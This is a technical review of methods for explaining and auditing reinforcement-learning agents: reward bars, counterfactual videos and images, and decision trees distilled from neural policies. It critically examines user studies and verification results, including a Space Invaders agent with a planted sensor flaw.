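| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

Guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so no group did better than guessing on the second agent. The researchers also picked these examples after seeing the results.

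Septon and colleagues caution that reward decomposition "may have been too suited" to their task, because participants had to rank reward components and the bars displayed a value for each one. The match was even closer in Ms. Pac-Man, where the researchers had determined the correct rankings partly from the agents' action values. The studies therefore show that people can read preferences off a chart more easily than they can infer them from short clips, but not that the chart would help anyone find a fault.

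The agents also learned with HRA, the rule that produced misleading values in the grid world. Septon and colleagues checked that an HRA agent in the highway environment earned about as much reward as an ordinary one. A failure as serious as the one at the wall is therefore unlikely there, but some bars may still have been inaccurate forecasts.

### Showing the action not taken

A bar shows the size of an expected gain or loss but not the events behind it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduced COViz, which shows what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. The program forces that action, lets the agent follow its policy for seven more steps, and returns to the original state. The viewer sees both outcomes in the same video. COViz adapts the DISAGREEMENTS method to a single agent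 and, like that method, chooses summary clips by comparing the states at the end of the two paths.

In two studies, people judged the preferences of three highway drivers from COViz videos, reward bars or both:

| What participants saw | Study 1 (115 people) | Study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Clips without an explanation | 31% correct | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
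| Both | 64% | 63% |

Combining COViz with the bars was significantly better than using either alone in both studies (p < 0.001), while COViz and the bars did not differ significantly from each other. In the second study everyone saw the combination last, so practice may have helped. This was not a problem in the first study, where each person saw only one kind of explanation.

Participants did not necessarily prefer the explanations that helped them. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked COViz first. Confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between conditions in either study.

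Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that forcing one action often makes little difference, because the agent can return to its original course. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. For an auditor, it may matter more that COViz can show the alternative at any state the agent visited, and that a viewer can see harm in a video even if the reward ignores it.

### Harm that has no bar

Reward bars show only what the designer put into the reward. The delivery robot's action values at the flower bed described earlier were 5.0 for crossing and 4.9 for going round. If neither route risks damage to the robot, the difference is +0.1 for speed and 0 for damage. The MSX would list no disadvantage, and an auditor who relied on it would see only that crossing is slightly faster.

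A chart can also leave out a harm that the reward penalizes. In the studies by Septon and colleagues and by Amitai and colleagues, all the highway drivers received −3 for a crash, but the charts had bars only for the three positive components. A viewer could see that a driver favored speed over changing lanes, but not how large an expected crash penalty it accepted in return. For a safety audit, a crash bar would probably be the most important one on the chart.

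Broad components hide differences too. A collision bar of −2 could mean a 20% chance of hitting a bin, with a penalty of 10 points, or a 2% chance of hitting a person, with a penalty of 100. Splitting the component would separate the two cases, but only if the reward or the simulator records what the robot hit.

Decomposition doesn't help when the reward has a single source, as in CoinRun. A chart with one bar labelled "coin" would look the same for an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end of the level, if the coin is always at the end.

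The list of bars can still show what the designer thought to reward or penalise. In the strategy game, the agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy left. Its six reward components covered damaging and destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities, but none covered tanks. This may explain why the agent ignored them, although Anderson and colleagues do not make the connection. At all three decisions involving tanks, people who had seen the bars predicted the agent's choice better than people who had not.

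An auditor can read such a list before watching the agent and look for what is missing. People may overlook the gap, as viewers in Huang and colleagues' study of critical states seem to have done.

### Asking people what should count

Septon and colleagues suggest eliciting reward components from users, so that the decomposition fits how users think about the task. This could mean relabelling components already in the reward or adding new ones.

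Relabelling is easier, and a language model can do some of it. *TalkToAgent* (2025) prompts a language model to split a reward function into named components, given the function's code and a description of the system. The result may be much easier to read, but no way of splitting the robot's reward will produce a component for gardens.

An auditor could instead add a component for measurement only. The agent's policy π stays as it is, and a program learns a separate value for the auditor's own penalty r_g by moving Q_g(s, a) towards

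r_g + γQ_g(s′, π(s′))

If each crossing carries a penalty of 5 and no other crossings follow, the comparison at the flower bed becomes +0.1 for speed, 0 for damage and −5 for gardens. The display should mark the garden bar as added by the auditor, because it played no part in the robot's choice. The method also needs a simulator or recordings in which a program can detect flower beds, and the auditor must think to include them.

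Turning a person's wishes into a reward for training is harder still. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) used language models to write rewards from descriptions of desired behaviour. Sometimes only two of eight simpler "flat" candidate rewards produced an agent that could complete the kitchen task. A designer who adds a garden term would have to test the retrained robot as a new agent.

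People also find it hard to judge a reward function by reading it. In a user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants tried to pick reward functions that would improve the agent's policy. They succeeded 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw a measure of how well each function's ranking of the agent's behaviour matched a person's ranking (p = 0.01).

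Such a comparison could reveal that a component is missing before anyone has identified it. If the auditor prefers a run that goes around the flower bed to one that crosses it, but the reward function gives the crossing run a higher score, the auditor knows that the reward omits something. The auditor would still need to see a run in which the robot crosses the flower bed, and the bars don't help find one.

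## Decision trees extracted from neural policies

A decision tree describes all of an agent's decisions, whereas a chart of action values describes only one. The tree is a set of yes-or-no tests on the state, and each answer leads to another test or to an action. Suppose the delivery robot's tree had a branch for "flower bed ahead, and the way round is longer" that ended in "drive straight on". An auditor who read that branch would learn that the robot drives across flower beds in that situation, without seeing a run in which it does.

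Researchers train a decision tree to imitate the neural policy, because the network doesn't contain a tree they can read off directly. Each internal node is a test on the policy's input, each leaf is an action, and the tree's depth is the largest number of tests on any path to a leaf.

### How VIPER builds a tree

The obvious approach is to record the network's play and train a tree to copy the recorded actions. But the tree will sometimes choose differently and end up in states that the network never reached, where it has nothing to copy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoided this by letting the tree play during training. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

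1. Let the network play several episodes, and store every state with the action the network chose.
2. Draw a training sample from the stored states, favouring those in which a mistake could cost most, and grow a tree from it.
3. Let the new tree play. In each state it reaches, store the action that the network would have chosen there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, keeping all the earlier states.
5. Return the tree that performs best in testing.

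For Atari Pong they used 80 rounds with ten runs in each. The idea of letting the tree play while the network supplies the answers comes from an earlier algorithm, DAGGER. VIPER adds the weighting in step 2, which gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of following the network and the second term is the value of the worst action. If the network always takes its highest-valued action, this is the importance score used by HIGHLIGHTS, so VIPER would draw a stored state at the robot's flight of steps (weight 30) 150 times as often as one at the flower bed (weight 0.2). Some networks output only action probabilities, and VIPER then uses the logarithm of each probability in place of the Q-value.

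Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with an example in which an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A turning just before the left end leads to a prize of 30, and the right end holds a slightly smaller prize. In a ten-step version, a policy that always goes left makes the best choice nine times out of ten but misses the turning and earns nothing, while one that always goes right makes the best choice only once and earns more than 29. Judging policies by how often they match the best action would therefore favour always going left, despite its lower reward.

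They also prove that a weighted version of DAGGER performs nearly as well as the network if its training error is small. The proof does not extend to VIPER, because the usual method of growing trees fails to meet its conditions, so developers have to measure how well each tree performs. In Atari Pong, where 21 is a perfect score, the weighting made the trees much smaller:

| Score reached | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
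|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees do not offer the best available trade-off between size and performance, so smaller trees may perform just as well.

### What the proofs covered

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because computers can check them. Each branch is a short list of comparisons, so a program can work through all the branches and prove statements about states that no test run has visited. They did this for four trees:

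| Task | Nodes | Property | Limits of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | Small changes to the inputs leave the action the same | Five states only |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | The agent never loses | Holds only after a repair |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | The pole stays up | First ten steps, with simplified physics |
| Cart-pole, standing still | 3 | The cart and pole return to balance | Small disturbances, with simplified physics |

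The Atari result concerns robustness. A policy is ε-robust at a state s₀ if it chooses the same action in every state whose inputs each differ from those of s₀ by at most ε. For example, if the ball is at height 38 and the tree switches action above 40, ε cannot be more than 2. At five randomly chosen states, the largest ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took less than three seconds. Bastani and colleagues tried the same calculation on a neural network with the same inputs, using a verification program called Reluplex. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree was much faster to check, but robustness at five states is little evidence of robustness at others, and a robust policy can still choose the wrong action.

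The simplified Pong game replaces the opponent with a wall, and its physics are fully known. The researchers tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If so, the agent would never lose, because the same argument applies after each return. They wrote the claim as a formula and ran Z3, a program that looks for values that make a formula false. Although the tree had played perfectly in tests, Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers fixed this by adding a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in such cases. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that no failures remained.

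In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. A tree with one test and two actions earned the maximum reward. Bastani and colleagues found that neither the network nor its tree was stable, meaning that the system did not settle back into balance after a disturbance. The reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height. They therefore extracted a new tree from a conventional controller designed for stability and proved that this tree was stable. The proof does not apply to the neural policy, and an auditor could not have detected that policy's lack of stability from its perfect score.

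### When the network stays in control

A developer can deploy the extracted tree instead of the network. A proof about the tree then applies to the deployed system, provided the proof uses an accurate model of the environment. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains its decisions, the proof does not apply to the network.

In simplified Pong, the failure that Z3 found in the extracted tree did not occur with the original network, so an auditor who attributed it to the network would have been wrong. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not tell whether the network had other failures. Repairing the tree would not have removed any that existed.

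The Atari tree could also have hidden a fault described earlier. Its seven inputs were the position and velocity of the ball and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the agent's own paddle. The network worked from images, which also show the opponent. If the network had learned to copy the opponent's paddle, as later Pong agents did, the tree could not have revealed this, because it had no input for that paddle. It would have reproduced the resulting moves from the position of the ball and appeared to play sensibly.

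### Trees for a team of drones

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to extend a proof about decision trees to the neural networks from which the trees were distilled. The networks control simulated drones that search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets and send one another messages. Trees that received the drones' raw observations matched the networks' choices only 78.2% of the time. With 50 features designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target, the match rose to 97.9%. In the main experiment, with five drones, each tree had a depth of 15 and about 1,800 internal nodes.

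The researchers translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems that involve chance. The model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The two unmet requirements were capturing all three targets within 200 steps (43.8%, with 50% required) and dividing up roles (68.8%, with 75% required).

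Farooq and Iqbal then give a worst-case limit for the networks. If tree and network differ in a share ε of states and an episode lasts H steps,

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + Hε

With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the right-hand side is 0.003 + 4.2 = 4.203. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this limit is useless, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To keep the limit below 1%, ε would have to be at most 0.007 / 200 = 0.000035, or one disagreement in about 28,600 states.

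They therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%. The trees and networks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on the three safety requirements in this comparison, and by 4.4 points on capturing all the targets. The simulation provides useful evidence about the networks, but an auditor could have run it without extracting a tree.

Farooq and Iqbal attribute the close match on safety to the fact that only 7% of the disagreements between tree and network occurred in states with another drone within two cells. Whether that is reassuring depends on how common such states are. If they make up 2% of all states, the tree and network disagree in 0.021 × 0.07 / 0.02, or about 7%, of them, which is more than three times the average rate of 2.1%.

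### A power-grid tree that outperformed its network

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) extracts a decision tree from a neural policy that relieves overloaded lines in a simulated power grid with 14 substations by changing how equipment connects to the substations. The researchers collected states in which at least one line was above 85% of its capacity and used them to grow a tree of depth 18 with 100 leaves. The tree matched the neural policy's first choice in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three choices in 99.9%.

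The second figure is less impressive than it looks. Two of the agent's 219 possible actions made up most of the network's choices under stress. If both are usually among the network's top three, a tree could score close to 100% by picking either. One leaf covers 89.6% of the samples. Dmitruka and Freivalds do not report how often a rule that always chose the most common action would have matched the network, so it is unclear how much the other 99 leaves add to the 78.3%.

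The tree controlled the grid better than the network did. It kept the grid running to the end in 59 of 100 new episodes of up to three weeks each, compared with 37 for the network and 3 for taking no action. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network had not finished learning and sometimes chose poor actions because it acts partly at random, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. They did not formally verify the tree, and in one episode it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its capacity. They recommend independent safety checks before deployment.

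The tree has a more serious problem as an explanation because it relies on different inputs from the network. When the researchers shuffled each input's values to test its importance, they found that the network depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree depended mainly on which part of a substation each piece of equipment was connected to. An operator who read the tree would learn a workable way to run this grid but would misunderstand what the network responds to. The operator would also be judging a safer controller than the network in use.

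### What 78.3% agreement leaves open

At 78.3% agreement, the tree and the network differ in 2,170 of every 10,000 decisions. Suppose the network takes an unacceptable action in 0.5% of states, or 50 of the 10,000. All 50 could be among the 2,170, and the tree would then show no sign of the problem. The tree could also take an unacceptable action in some of those 2,170 states where the network does not. The drone trees differ from their networks in 210 of every 10,000 decisions, which is still more than four times the 50 that would be enough to hide the problem.

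If the disagreements were spread randomly across states, the tree would reproduce about 39 of the 50 bad decisions. But a leaf assigns the same action to every state that reaches it, normally the most common action in its training sample. If the 50 states share a leaf with 500 others in which the network behaves well, the tree reproduces none of the bad decisions.

Missing the whole habit would lower overall fidelity by only half a percentage point, so an auditor should ask for agreement on each kind of action separately. Suppose the network takes the bad action in 50 states and the tree takes it in 40, with only 10 states in common. The resulting 70 disagreements lower overall fidelity by just 0.7 percentage points. Yet the tree has missed four-fifths of the network's bad decisions, and three-quarters of the bad decisions it shows are ones the network doesn't make.

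Reward cannot replace this check. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) imitated a deep Q-network in Lunar Lander with two kinds of surrogate. A decision tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to score each action, agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4%. Whether an auditor chose the surrogate by fidelity or by return, it would have performed very differently from the network.

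A perfect match can be uninformative too. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents in the same study repeated one action throughout the recorded games, so every surrogate matched it perfectly. This does not show that a surrogate would still match in situations where the agent acted differently.

### Whether people can read the trees

A tree with 1,800 tests is transparent only in a limited sense. Anyone can trace one decision with at most 15 comparisons, but an auditor looking for an unknown fault has to consider every leaf. At ten seconds per leaf, reading one drone's tree would take about five hours, and reading the trees for all five drones would take about 25. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction for VIPER trees, where a computer can always list the tests that led to an action but people cannot work through a deep tree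 themselves.

Readers also need to know what the tests mean. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extracts trees from agents that play Atari games. The agents' networks compress each set of screen images into 16 numbers, or features, which the trees test. One branch of a Ms. Pac-Man tree starts by checking whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Nobody has established what feature 12 represents, so an auditor could follow the branch correctly without learning whether it concerns a ghost, a pellet or a wall.

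The original SILVER method fits a simple model to states on the border between two actions. To find these states, it uses Shapley values, which divide a network's output among its inputs by averaging how much each input adds to every possible combination of the others. It groups states with similar Shapley values and picks one state near the border between each pair of groups. Qian and Zhao's version also runs the network on each of these border states to see which action it would take. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, so the training set contains only 36 states. ReShap dropped this selection and trained its surrogates on all the states the agent visited in 1,000 episodes.

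Both projects tested whether people could follow a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues recruited 50 participants. Each person completed four trials, using the tree to work out the next action, and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The researchers also recorded how long each answer took.

In the example from *ReShap*, feature 13 is 6.81, above the threshold of 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0, below 1.97, and feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08, so the reader goes left twice and reaches action 7. The researchers scored answers against the tree, so a participant who compares the numbers correctly could score 100% even if the network would have chosen a different action. The test measures whether people can use the tree, a skill an auditor needs, but it cannot show that they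 understand the agent.

### Trees, text and programs

*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) compared ways of presenting a policy. Participants received a decision tree, a program or one of two kinds of text, and predicted a car's actions. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) appears to describe the same experiment and reports 231 participants.

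People given the tree predicted more actions correctly than people given text, by an estimated 1.14 questions for the basic text (p < 0.01) and 1.26 for the modified text (p < 0.001). The tree's advantage remained significant when the researchers accounted for participants' confidence. Yet participants rated the text as more usable than the tree or the program, and they found the program the hardest to use.

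Participants with more computer science experience also leaned more towards programs and trees and less towards text. An auditor with a technical background may therefore get more from a tree than the average participant did. However, participants only predicted the car's actions and did not look for faults.

### What pruning removes

If large trees are hard to read, developers can try to cut them down. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves from ten trained agents and tested three ways of pruning them. Their own method, which did best in most tasks, counts how often play passes through each node and removes the least-used ones. It then runs the smaller tree and accepts the change only if the reward is at least

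R_min = min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), Γ)

where R_prev is the reward before the cut, Δ is the loss allowed in one step, Φ is the lowest reward allowed overall, and Γ is the original reward minus Δ. Suppose the original tree earns 200, with Δ = 10 and Φ = 160. The first cut must leave a reward of at least 190. If the tree then earns 190, the next cut may take it down to 180, and later cuts may continue to 160.

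In cart-pole, the last step reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without loss of performance. The results for a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls were much less even:

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

A tree with 32 leaves earned a higher reward than one with 116, so a smaller tree doesn't always perform worse. Rewards also varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations from 91 to 164 for these trees, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Ringer and Tokic used the number of leaves as a proxy for readability and didn't test it with human readers. They acknowledge that a larger tree with clear inputs may be easier to understand than a smaller one.

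The method prunes branches that are rarely reached in play and add little reward. This suits a developer who plans to deploy the tree, but it is risky for an auditor who wants to understand the network. A branch in which the delivery robot crosses a flower bed to save a second could easily meet both conditions. Pruning it might stop a robot that runs on the tree from crossing flower beds, but the original network would still cross them, and the tree would no longer show this to the auditor. An auditor should therefore see the tree before pruning, or at least a list of the removed branches and what the network does in those states.

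### Same actions, different rules

Two trees can choose nearly the same actions without sharing a single test. In Pong, for example, one might follow the ball and the other the opponent's paddle. A high rate of agreement between two versions of an agent therefore does not show that they respond to the same things. Trees can also share most of their rules and behave differently. Changing the action at the largest leaf of the power-grid tree would leave the other 99 leaves the same, but the new tree would choose a different action from the old one in 89.6% of the samples, so an auditor cannot tell how similarly two versions behave from how similar their trees look.

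Disagreements between trees and networks add up across a team of drones. Each of the five drones' trees matches its network in 97.9% of states. If the disagreements are independent, all five trees match at the same time in only about 90% of steps (0.979⁵), so in about one step out of ten, at least one tree would choose a different action from its network.

The safety calculation for the drones also combines parts. PRISM could not handle the whole team at once, so Farooq and Iqbal calculated the probability of a collision for each pair of drones and added the results:

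P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide)

This calculation never underestimates the total risk if the figures for the pairs are correct. But those figures depend on a statistical model of how the other drones behave, and Farooq and Iqbal estimate that they could be wrong by up to 0.08 percentage points per pair. Five drones form ten pairs, so the errors could raise the total from 0.3% to 1.1%, above the 1% limit. Seven drones form 21 pairs, and the errors could raise their total from 0.41% to 2.09%. Farooq and Iqbal state that the risk would still be well below 1%, which contradicts their own figures. Errors that large in every pair are unlikely, and the simulations found far fewer collisions, but the calculation does not guarantee that the risk stays within the limit, even for a team that uses the trees.

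### Reading only the branches that matter for safety

Farooq and Iqbal do not expect anyone to read 1,800 tests, so for auditing they suggest tracing only the paths that lead to collision-prone leaves, which gives smaller trees of 8 to 15 nodes. A reader could check in minutes which distances and messages come before a dangerous move. The method works only for hazards that someone has already defined.

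An auditor can test a branch of the extracted tree on the original network. If the branch applies when another drone is within two cells and ends in "move right", a program can generate, say, 400 states that meet this condition and count how often the network moves right. A count of 390 would support the branch as a description of the network, while a count of 150 would refute it. The auditor needs only a copy of the network that accepts chosen inputs. This test cannot reveal dangerous behavior that is missing from the tree, so the program should also sample states near collisions without using the tree and list the network's most common actions there.

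## Picking out the defective Space Invaders agent

Counterfactual states can also show an auditor what an agent responds to. If a delivery robot swerves when a dog is ahead but would otherwise drive straight on, the same scene without the dog is a counterfactual state. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that draws such states for agents that play Atari games. The researchers intended it for acceptance testing, in which someone with no machine learning expertise judges an agent before deployment, and they tested it on an agent with a planted flaw.

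### How the system draws a counterfactual state

The agent's network compresses recent screen images into 256 numbers, z, and turns these into a probability for each action, π(z). Olson and colleagues trained three more networks on frames from the agent's play:

- The encoder, E, compresses a frame s into 16 numbers, E(s).
- The discriminator, D, tries to work out the agent's action probabilities from those 16 numbers.
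- The generator, G, redraws the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities together.

Training adjusts the encoder and generator to make this quantity small, averaged over all frames:

‖G(E(s), π(z)) − s‖² − λH(D(E(s)))

The first term is the error in the redrawn frame. H is the entropy of the discriminator's guess, which is highest when the discriminator rates every action as equally likely, and λ sets the weight of the entropy. The encoder therefore learns to leave out information that would reveal the action, and the generator has to supply it from the action probabilities. For example, if the ship's position affects the agent's choice, the generator should move the ship when the probabilities change.

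Simply setting the probability of a different action a′ to 100% could produce unrealistic images. A fourth network therefore compresses z into a point w, in a space where nearby points correspond to plausible internal states of the agent. Starting from the current frame's point w₀, the system looks for the w that minimises

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(w, a′))

where π(w, a′) is the probability of a′ at w. The first term keeps the change small and the second favours a′. If moving to a new point raises the probability of a′ from 0.1 to 0.9, the second term falls from −0.11 to −2.30, so the move is worthwhile if the squared distance is less than about 2.2. The generator then draws a frame from the new probabilities and the original 16 numbers. A coloured overlay highlights what has changed.

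No step in this procedure runs the agent on the finished image to check that it would choose a′.

In a separate study, 30 people rated Space Invaders images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and images from a stripped-down version of the system 1.93. Olson and colleagues report no significant difference between the real and generated frames (p = 0.458), although the gap was nearly a full point. The system also made some obvious mistakes, such as drawing two submarines when the game has only one.

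### Retrieving a real frame

A simpler method needs no generator. The agent plays for 25 million time steps, and a program stores every frame with its z and the agent's action. To explain a new frame, the program searches the stored frames in which the agent took a different action and retrieves the one whose z is closest to the new frame's.

A retrieved frame always looks real, but even 25 million frames may contain no close match. Some retrieved frames had many more or fewer enemies than the original, or came from a game that had just restarted. The viewer then sees dozens of differences and can't tell which matter. The recordings also included random moves, so unless the researchers removed these, some frames may show an action the agent would not have chosen.

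### Sixty people and two agents

Olson and colleagues wanted a flaw that people could not see in footage. When they hid half the screen from an agent, it played only in the visible half. When they hid the bullets, it spent most of the game sheltering under the barriers. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent learned where they were. Finally, the researchers hid the agent's own ship. This agent needed 160 million game steps of training, but its average score nearly matched a normal agent's.

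Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning took part, 30 for each kind of image. They played Space Invaders for five minutes and watched one full game by each agent. They knew that one agent had "a malfunction in its sensors". They said which one they thought it was and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then studied 20 explanations, ten per agent, and ticked which of the four objects each agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a tally of their ticks and answered the original questions again.

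| Images | When they answered | Correct agent | Wrong agent | Can't tell | Named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | After footage | 17 (57%) | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Generated | After explanations | 27 (90%) | 2 | 1 | 18 (60%) |
| Retrieved | After footage | 19 (63%) | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Retrieved | After explanations | 14 (47%) | 9 | 7 | 5 (17%) |

The generated images clearly helped. Both groups went through the same procedure, so a second chance to answer does not explain why only one group improved. In the group shown retrieved frames, correct answers fell from 63% to 47%, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Wrong answers stayed at nine while "can't tell" answers rose from two to seven, so the retrieved frames seem to have made people less sure rather than more often wrong.

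The paper's other statistics are unreliable. It gives two p-values for the same improvement with generated images, 0.0011 and 10⁻⁹. It also describes the retrieved frames as a significant help (p = 0.0009), which contradicts its table. The values 0.0011 and 0.0009 match a calculation that treats the first answers as fixed and tests only whether the second answers were distributed differently. With the retrieved frames, the distribution did change, mainly because more people chose "can't tell". The published totals don't show who changed their answer, but they still support the improvement with generated images. In the least favourable case, 13 people switched to the correct answer and three switched away from it, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

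The videos may also have been more informative than Olson and colleagues intended. Across both groups, 36 people chose the flawed agent after watching them and 19 chose the normal one. If all 55 had guessed at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. But everyone judged the same pair of agents, so the flawed one may have looked worse for a reason unrelated to its defect.

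None of the 60 participants named the right flaw from footage, though about seven or eight should have done so by luck, since a random guess at both the agent and the object would be right one time in eight. People apparently found it implausible that an agent could play without seeing its own ship, and the generated images overcame that assumption.

### What else helped the participants

The ship stayed in place in every generated image for the flawed agent but often moved in the images for the normal agent. Participants also had to consider 20 times whether the agent was paying attention to the ship, and they then saw a bar graph of how often they had ticked it for each agent. One participant in the generated-image group said that this graph influenced the decision most. The 90% result therefore reflects the images, highlights, guided questions and bar graph together.

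The four objects on the checklist corresponded to the four possible flaws. An auditor without that list would have to come up with the ship as a candidate on their own.

The researchers also used different settings for the two agents. They set λ to 100 for the flawed agent, compared with about 50 for most agents, so that its images would show visible changes. This was a reasonable way to get usable images, but they already knew which agent was flawed. An auditor would have to choose λ without knowing this, and images made with a higher λ may look different for reasons unrelated to a flaw.

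### Judging one agent instead of two

As in the hint-pixel survey of saliency maps, participants could compare the flawed agent with a sound one. The flawed agent's low count for the ship stood out because the sound agent's count was higher. Someone who saw only one agent's tally would not know what count to expect from a sound agent.

Signal detection theory, which models judgements as noisy impressions, gives a rough idea of how much the comparison helps. Suppose that flawed agents look worse than sound ones by d′ standard deviations on average. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

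accuracy with a pair = Φ(d′/√2)

accuracy with one agent = Φ(d′/2)

The second formula assumes that half the agents are flawed and that the viewer is equally ready to approve or reject. An accuracy of 90% with pairs gives d′ ≈ 1.81, which corresponds to about 82% with single agents.

Suppose that only five agents in a hundred are flawed. An auditor with the same ability would reject about four of the five, but also about 17 of the 95 sound ones, so about 80% of the rejections would be mistaken. The auditor could reject fewer sound agents by demanding stronger evidence, but would then miss more flawed ones. Olson and colleagues could not measure this trade-off, because anyone who picked the wrong agent missed the flaw and raised a false alarm at the same time.

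### Images that rarely changed the action

*GANterfactual-RL*, whose authors include Olson, tested the generated images by giving them back to the same two Space Invaders agents and checking whether each agent chose the intended action. The normal agent did so for 18% of the images and the flawed agent for 17%, so most of the images were not counterfactual states.

Two details of this test may have lowered the figures. The agents normally receive four successive frames, but in the test they received four copies of one image. The test also covered every possible action, whereas Olson and colleagues had shown participants only the action that required the largest internal change. Even so, the captions under many of the images in the user study were probably false.

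People still found the flaw despite this, because they only needed to notice that the ship never moved. The method removes what predicts the agent's action and redraws it, so an object that the agent ignores tends to stay in place even if the agent would not take the intended action in the finished image. An auditor asking about tailgating would need more accurate images. If an image of a 20-metre gap is captioned as one where the agent would brake, but the agent would keep going, the auditor is misled.

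The newer method groups frames by the action the agent chooses and trains a generator to translate frames from one group to another. A discriminator classifies each translated frame as real or fake and by the action it belongs to. The generator must also translate the frame back, which discourages unnecessary changes. The translated frames led the agent to choose the intended action for 70% of the normal agent's frames and 53% of the flawed agent's. In one example, the method also left the flawed agent's ship in place, but the researchers did not ask people to find the flaw using these images.

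### Better understanding, no better choices

Instead, they tested the images on three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One learned from the normal score, one received reward only for eating power pills, and one received a small reward for every step it survived. Participants saw five important frames per agent, chosen with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and named the objects that mattered most to its strategy. This question asked indirectly about the agent's goal, which Towers and colleagues later asked about directly.

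The results for the 81 participants included in the analysis were:

| Images | People | Agents understood, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original frames only | 30 | 0.80 |
| With images from Olson and colleagues' method | 28 | 1.18 |
| With images from the new method | 23 | 1.65 |

Participants who saw the new images did significantly better than those who saw no images (p = 0.001) and those who saw the older ones (p = 0.038). Those who saw the older images scored higher than the group without images, although the researchers had expected the older images to mislead people. The comparison may overstate the benefit of both methods, because the study excluded people who never looked at a counterfactual image, a check that nobody in the group without images could fail. Exclusions removed seven of the 30 people in the new method's group and none from the group without images.

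Participants then chose which of two agents should play for them to score more points or to survive longer. Neither kind of image helped significantly. The researchers point out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. Eating blue ghosts is worth so many points that an aggressive agent can outscore one that survives longer, but many people assume the agent that survives longer will score more. An auditor may likewise understand a strategy but misjudge its consequences.

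People who saw only the original frames were also more satisfied than those who saw the older images (3.77 vs. 3.20 out of 5, p = 0.004). The paper reports p = 0.996 for a test of whether the new images increased satisfaction. A test in the opposite direction would give about 0.004, so people were probably less satisfied with the new images than with the original frames alone, although the new images helped them understand the agents better.

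### Counterfactual states that the agent can reach

A small change to the picture may be impossible in the game or take many moves to bring about. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) therefore searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one in which the agent would choose a′. It favours short sequences of actions that the agent is likely to take and that reliably end in such a state. For instance, three actions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.36, which gives a penalty of 0.64 for unlikely behaviour. If the agent chooses a′ at the end of eight out of ten simulations, the penalty for uncertainty is 0.2.

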